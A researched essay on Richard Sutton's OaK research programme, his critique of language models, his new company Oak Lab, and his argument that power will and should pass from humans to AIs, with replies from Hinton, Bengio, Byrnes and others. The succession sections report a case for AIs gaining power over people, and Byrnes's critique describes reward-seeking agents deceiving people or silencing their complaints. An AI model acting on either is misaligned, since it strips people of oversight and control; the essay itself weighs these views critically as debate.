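3. It learns an option that solves the subtask: go to the handle, turn it, push, and stop once the door is open.
4. It learns a model of the option, including how long it takes and where the robot ends up.
5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as a single move instead of hundreds of small ones.

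The robot can then use the results to build further features and repeat the process, without needing a programmer to tell it that doors matter. All parts of OaK are supposed to keep learning. Each weight has its own step size, like the α in the formula above, and the machine learns to adjust these step sizes too.

Some components of OaK exist, but nobody has built the whole system. Temporal-difference learning works, researchers have studied options for decades, and continual backpropagation partly addresses loss of plasticity. In a 2025 talk, Sutton sorted the components by progress. According to notes by the blogger galtay, he thought some seemed done, others would be done if continual deep learning worked, and at least one had many ideas behind it but no specific proposal. The Chinese-language *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said OaK could not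 be built yet and human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

At the same conference, he gave a 10 percent chance of people understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, as Jin (2026) reports in *When Will the "Era of Experience" Have Its ChatGPT Moment?*, also in Chinese. The Alberta Plan's ten years end in 2032, so on those odds its main goal will probably take longer.

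### The dispute over language models

Sutton argues that large language models are the wrong place to start. They learn to predict what a person would say, and he thinks this gives them no goal and no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Patel objected that predicting the next word is itself a goal. Sutton answered that a goal must involve changing the world, and a system that only predicts words does not influence what comes next.

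Patel then asked why developers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton admitted that there was "never any reason why that has to be bad", but he objected on historical grounds. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he had argued that AI researchers keep building in human knowledge and then lose out to general methods that make better use of computing power. He expects the same to happen to language models. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI will come to learn mainly from its own interactions with the world, because these can supply new data long after human data runs short.

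Sutton repeated the argument at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026. *Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026, in Chinese) reports that he called current AI very useful but said that language models lack goals and rewards and that learning from human data cannot produce new knowledge.

Taken literally, that was already hard to defend. Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". The model could not have copied the answer from a person, because nobody had found it. Stronger results followed, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient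 computation, which OpenAI released in October. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The best reply on Sutton's side is that reinforcement learning may explain such models' discoveries. A computer can check many mathematical answers, so a developer can reward a model for getting them right. The model then has a goal and learns by trial and error. Sutton had already accepted part of this in 2025, when he told Patel that in mathematics the models "can have a goal to find the proof".

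He was more explicit in a talk in June 2026, where he said discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. In other words, a system has to produce different ideas, test them and keep the good ones. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he criticised "ordinary" generative AI for lacking the evaluation step. But he also named systems he thought capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. His criticism is much more plausible if it covers only models that imitate people and never test their own output.

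Even then, the starting point is a problem for him. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary, repeats an argument from an online discussion that reinforcement learning with automatic checks only sharpens what a language model can already do. The trained model does better than the original when each gets one try at a problem, but only slightly better when each gets many tries and needs to succeed only once. If that is true of the models behind the 2026 proofs, much of the credit belongs to their earlier training on human text. If not, reinforcement learning added new abilities, which is roughly what Patel had suggested. Either way, the language model was a good place to start, at least for mathematics.

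Sutton could answer that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. The proofs also do not address his complaint about frozen weights, but reinforcement learning has not solved that problem either. According to the National University of Singapore, Sutton acknowledged in a talk there that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn continually.

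### Oak Lab and the Amii post

On 13 July 2026, four days before the conference speech, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies to start a company called Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton praised Carmack and said he and Javed wanted to take "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

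The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places Oak Lab in Toronto. The company's long-term goal is a machine with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reported Oak Lab's claim that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying old data. That would save energy, but it makes forgetting harder to avoid, because replaying old data is a common way to prevent it.

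Sutton almost certainly still holds his Amii post. On 1 November 2026, Amii's *Richard S. Sutton* listed him as Chief Scientific Advisor, Fellow, Canada CIFAR AI Chair and professor. The profile also still listed his job at Keen, so Amii had not fully updated it. But Amii has announced no departure, his chair was renewed only two months before he founded Oak Lab, and he had held the Amii post alongside a job at Keen for three years.

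## Sutton's case for AI succession and the replies to it

Sutton thinks that power and leadership will pass from humans to AIs, or to humans enhanced by AI. He calls this succession and thinks people should welcome it. Several of his critics accept much of his case that succession will happen but reject his view that it would be good.

### How the argument developed

*Creating Human-level AI*, a set of Sutton's slides from about 2015, already contained the main ideas. In it he called sharing power with AIs "the hard problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop without coercion. He argued that slavery makes enemies, so people who make superintelligent slaves will have "super-intelligent adversaries". He wanted people to accept that they would not control all AIs, to set up legal, political and cultural arrangements for living with AIs, and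 to include AIs in their "circle of empathy". He added that "conventional humans will be less important".

His definition covers only an AI that doesn't want to do the work. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hope to build AIs that want to help and so wouldn't have to be coerced. One could still object to creating a mind with such wants, but that is different from the objection that slavery would backfire.

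At Amii's AI Week in April 2022, Sutton urged Alberta's researchers to understand intelligence well enough to create more intelligent beings, or to become them. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), he compared this to the rise of human life on Earth.

In 2023, Sutton discussed AI alignment at a conference in Toronto. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones and asked who would get to define them. He suggested that some advanced AIs should be more like citizens than tools, but made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He warned that if people kept AIs in an inferior position, the AIs might eventually assert themselves as humanity's "successors".

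By September 2025 Sutton had a four-step argument, which he gave in a keynote in Shanghai and in his interview with Patel. He returned to the subject at UCLA in February 2026.

### The four premises

Sutton put the argument to Patel roughly like this:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
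3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AIs or "augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps, but some are weaker than others.

The first is true as a description, and events in 2026 have tested how much it matters. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios (December 2026) reported in "AI leaders beg" that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei then proposed that governments have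 the power to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel summarises Anthropic's reasons for wanting the option to slow down: AI is already speeding up AI development, people play a shrinking part in it, and small faults could compound as models build their successors.

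Because only a handful of companies build the strongest models, an agreement among them and a few governments could slow AI considerably, even without a unified humanity. But even Amodei opposes a general pause, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Sutton is probably right that nobody will stop AI for good. His critics, however, mostly care about whether people can delay it or influence which kind of AI takes over, and his premise doesn't rule out either. He also argues against coordination while treating its absence as a fact, so people who followed his advice would help make his premise true.

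Sutton used to be less certain about the second premise. In the slides, he thought human-level AI would "very probably" come eventually and put the chance at about 90 percent. The premise may also be unnecessary, because companies can build powerful systems without understanding them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this point about current AI in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He thinks signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems come from something very complex inside them, which people can neither fully explain nor predict. If succession came through machines like that, Sutton would be right about the outcome, but he would lose one of his reasons for welcoming it, that people will understand the minds they design.

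Few people dispute the third premise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who is firmly against succession, says in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that almost no one thinks it impossible for AI systems to exceed human abilities.

Sutton's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award in 2018, partly agrees with it, but he adds a condition that Sutton does not. The Ottawa Business Journal quotes Hinton as saying that if things much more intelligent than people want control, they will get it. He thinks an AI might well want it, because power makes almost any other goal easier to achieve, but he concludes that researchers have to find out how to stop AIs "ever wanting to get control".

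Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, hopes to avoid the problem by building AI that doesn't pursue goals. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes "Scientist AIs" that would try to understand the world and could also monitor AIs that do act on goals. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", and by that definition a system without goals is not intelligent. If intelligence means being good at getting what one wants, it is not surprising that the most intelligent agents end up with the most resources.

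The dispute is about whether people can build an AI that is just as useful but has no goals of its own. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought they could, since the goals need not be the AI's own and "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". But competition might work against such servants, which would not last if the companies and armies that gave their AIs more freedom did better than the rest.

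At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to linking intelligence with domination. He said history had virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less intelligent ones. This claim is doubtful, since humans have wiped out many species. Sutton replied that he too wanted to avoid dominance. According to Rifat, the speakers also agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with calling AI succession "inevitable".

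The conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because "AIs or augmented humans" covers both a world where people gradually improve their own minds and one where people die out. Someone could be happy with the first and still do everything possible to prevent the second.

### Offspring and the age of design

Sutton welcomes succession for several reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks finally understanding them would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as alien and be horrified. He admitted to Patel that it was odd for such a strong feeling to be a choice.

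Patel replied that kinship with a successor is not much reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to it. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub and thinks people should worry unless they know it won't turn on them (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

Sutton suggested that humans might be like the Neanderthals, who in his comparison gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. But the Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch. They disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, leaving behind a little of their DNA, so the comparison supports his critics' case more than his own.

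Sutton makes his largest claim from what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He calls plants, animals and people "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. A couple can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make and can change it quickly and deliberately, and AIs could design other AIs. Sutton counts the arrival of designed beings as one of four great stages of the universe. He put the idea in the title of his 2025 talk at Amii's conference, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*.

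The line between replication and design is less clear than Sutton's argument suggests. Sutton advises AI researchers to design only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. A machine built that way is only partly designed, and its makers may understand how it learns without understanding what it has learned. He also expects people to copy trained AIs instead of teaching each one from scratch, which is a kind of replication. Coming later in the history of the universe also doesn't necessarily make something better, as nuclear weapons show.

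In *The future of AI*, the abstract of the UCLA talk, Sutton (2026) says AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". If something is certain to happen, it makes sense to prepare for it and not to waste effort resisting it, but that certainty is no reason for pride. Everyone will die, for example, and few people are proud of it.

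Succession could take many forms, though, and Sutton told Patel that these include "bad outcomes". People may have some influence over which one they get. Three months earlier, he had sounded much more confident in a lecture in Singapore, where he called the result of AI development an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

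Others share Sutton's expectation that AI will take over from humans. A programme by Info-Tech Research Group introduces Robin Hanson, who writes about the future of AI, as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans, "almost certainly as a species". Russell describes a more extreme group who argue "that we should just get rid of human beings altogether".

Sutton's position is milder. When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he said "I don't think that's true at all" and predicted a more exciting world for them. His prediction is compatible with his fourth premise, because people can lead interesting lives without power, as most do today. But humans would then depend on the goodwill of whoever had the power.

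### Central control and fear

Sutton applies similar ideas to AI policy. In *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*, Hemmadi (2025) reports that Sutton used Amii's conference to object to calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He saw these proposals as attempts at central control driven by fear, and likened them to tariffs and restrictions on speech. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", which BetaKit's summary on Ground News describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to mutual benefit.

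In Singapore, Sutton warned that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) quotes him as saying in Heidelberg that it is "far too early for regulation about AI" and reports that he described his views as libertarian. He asked who would control AI if someone were to do so, and suggested it might be the US government or Donald Trump. His model of a good society is a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates.

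The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, even for someone who doesn't share Sutton's optimism about AI. But a reef is dangerous for its weaker inhabitants even though nothing dominates it. The reef model also conflicts with the fourth premise, that the most intelligent agents gain power over time. If they do, humans will not be among the balanced forces for long. AIs might hold each other in check, but that would protect people only if some of the AIs had a reason to protect them.

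In the 2015 slides, Sutton wanted legal and political mechanisms to make coexistence work, and someone would have to enforce them. But he told BTA that he did not know how anyone could regulate genuinely intelligent machines, which weakens a reply he could make, that the time for rules will come when such machines exist.

"The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown," Sutton said in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. He feared that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and was disappointed that fellow researchers were helping to demonise their own field. He did worry that people believe false things chatbots tell them, though he blamed gullible users for that, and he said he would not work on military AI.

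Sutton went further in Shanghai, where he said that fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some companies may well gain from rules that keep out competitors. But Sutton may benefit from light regulation, since he worked for an AI start-up when he said this and has since founded his own. These motives don't show whether the danger is real.

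Bengio's account of his own motives doesn't fit the charge. He had known the arguments for AI safety for some time without taking them seriously. After ChatGPT appeared, he began to think about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years, and he attributes his change of direction to "love, not fear". Clark defends fear as the appropriate response to systems that their makers cannot fully explain, whether or not those systems are conscious.

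### Whether AIs would have good values

Patel suggested treating AIs as parents treat their children. Sensible parents don't plan their children's careers in detail, but they try to give them good values in case they end up in positions of power. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, and that this might be a reasonable target for AI.

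Sutton didn't reject the idea, but added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is a significant concession, because his first premise, that nobody can decide for all of humanity, implies that nobody can consent for all of humanity either. Many people would object to losing power to AIs, and according to his argument they would lose it anyway.

Silver and Sutton deal with safety more directly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that when AIs act on their own for long periods, people have fewer chances to step in, and that AIs which rely less on human data may be harder to understand. But they think an AI that learns from experience could also notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People's reactions could also help correct a bad reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the AI gets. In their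 example, an AI is making as many paperclips as possible, and signs of human concern lead to a change in its reward function before it uses up all the Earth's resources. They admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AIs will be reinforcement learning agents. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about them. An agent rewarded for signs of human approval can earn that reward by helping people, but also by deceiving them or stopping them from complaining, and trial and error favours whichever of these works.

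In the comments on his post, Byrnes says he expects AI companies to fix flagrant lying and cheating in their current models. He is concerned about later systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and hardly any from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that programmers have to write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so they can't simply tell the machine to be kind.

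Continual learning, which Sutton wants, would help with part of this, because an agent that keeps learning soon gets used to a new situation, and people can correct its mistakes there. Byrnes makes an exception for irreversible actions, where a correction comes too late. Handing power to machines smarter than people could be one such action.

The same problem affects the comparison with children. Byrnes pointed out that people already entrust the future to the next generation, whose choices they can't predict. One commenter replied that this was acceptable only because later generations could repair the mistakes of earlier ones. Advanced AI might make such repairs impossible, for example by letting one generation lock in its values permanently.

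Byrnes doesn't rule out AIs inheriting the future. He thinks an AI with human-like reasoning and social instincts might do as well at ethics as people do, or better, since programmers could adjust the strength of its drives. He calls this a "least bad option" and admits that it could depend on getting a single system right. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI could keep people safe without being under their control, as parents do for a child, though humans would then be in the child's position.

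Sutton puts less weight on what AIs feel. According to NUS, he argued in Singapore that people should change the AIs' surroundings rather than the AIs themselves, so that cooperation would come naturally to them. Byrnes argues that cooperation requires only weighing benefits against drawbacks, not friendship or compassion. AIs that worked with people only because it benefited them would stop when it no longer did. Sutton expects people to become less important, so they would have less and less to offer AIs.

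Sutton does take bad goals seriously in one case. He told Patel that an AI that absorbed knowledge from its own copies might take in viruses or "hidden goals" that could destroy it. He didn't explain why people should worry less about hidden goals in AIs than the AIs themselves should.

Sutton doesn't seem to have replied to Byrnes in public, and no colleague at Amii appears to have publicly supported or opposed the succession argument.
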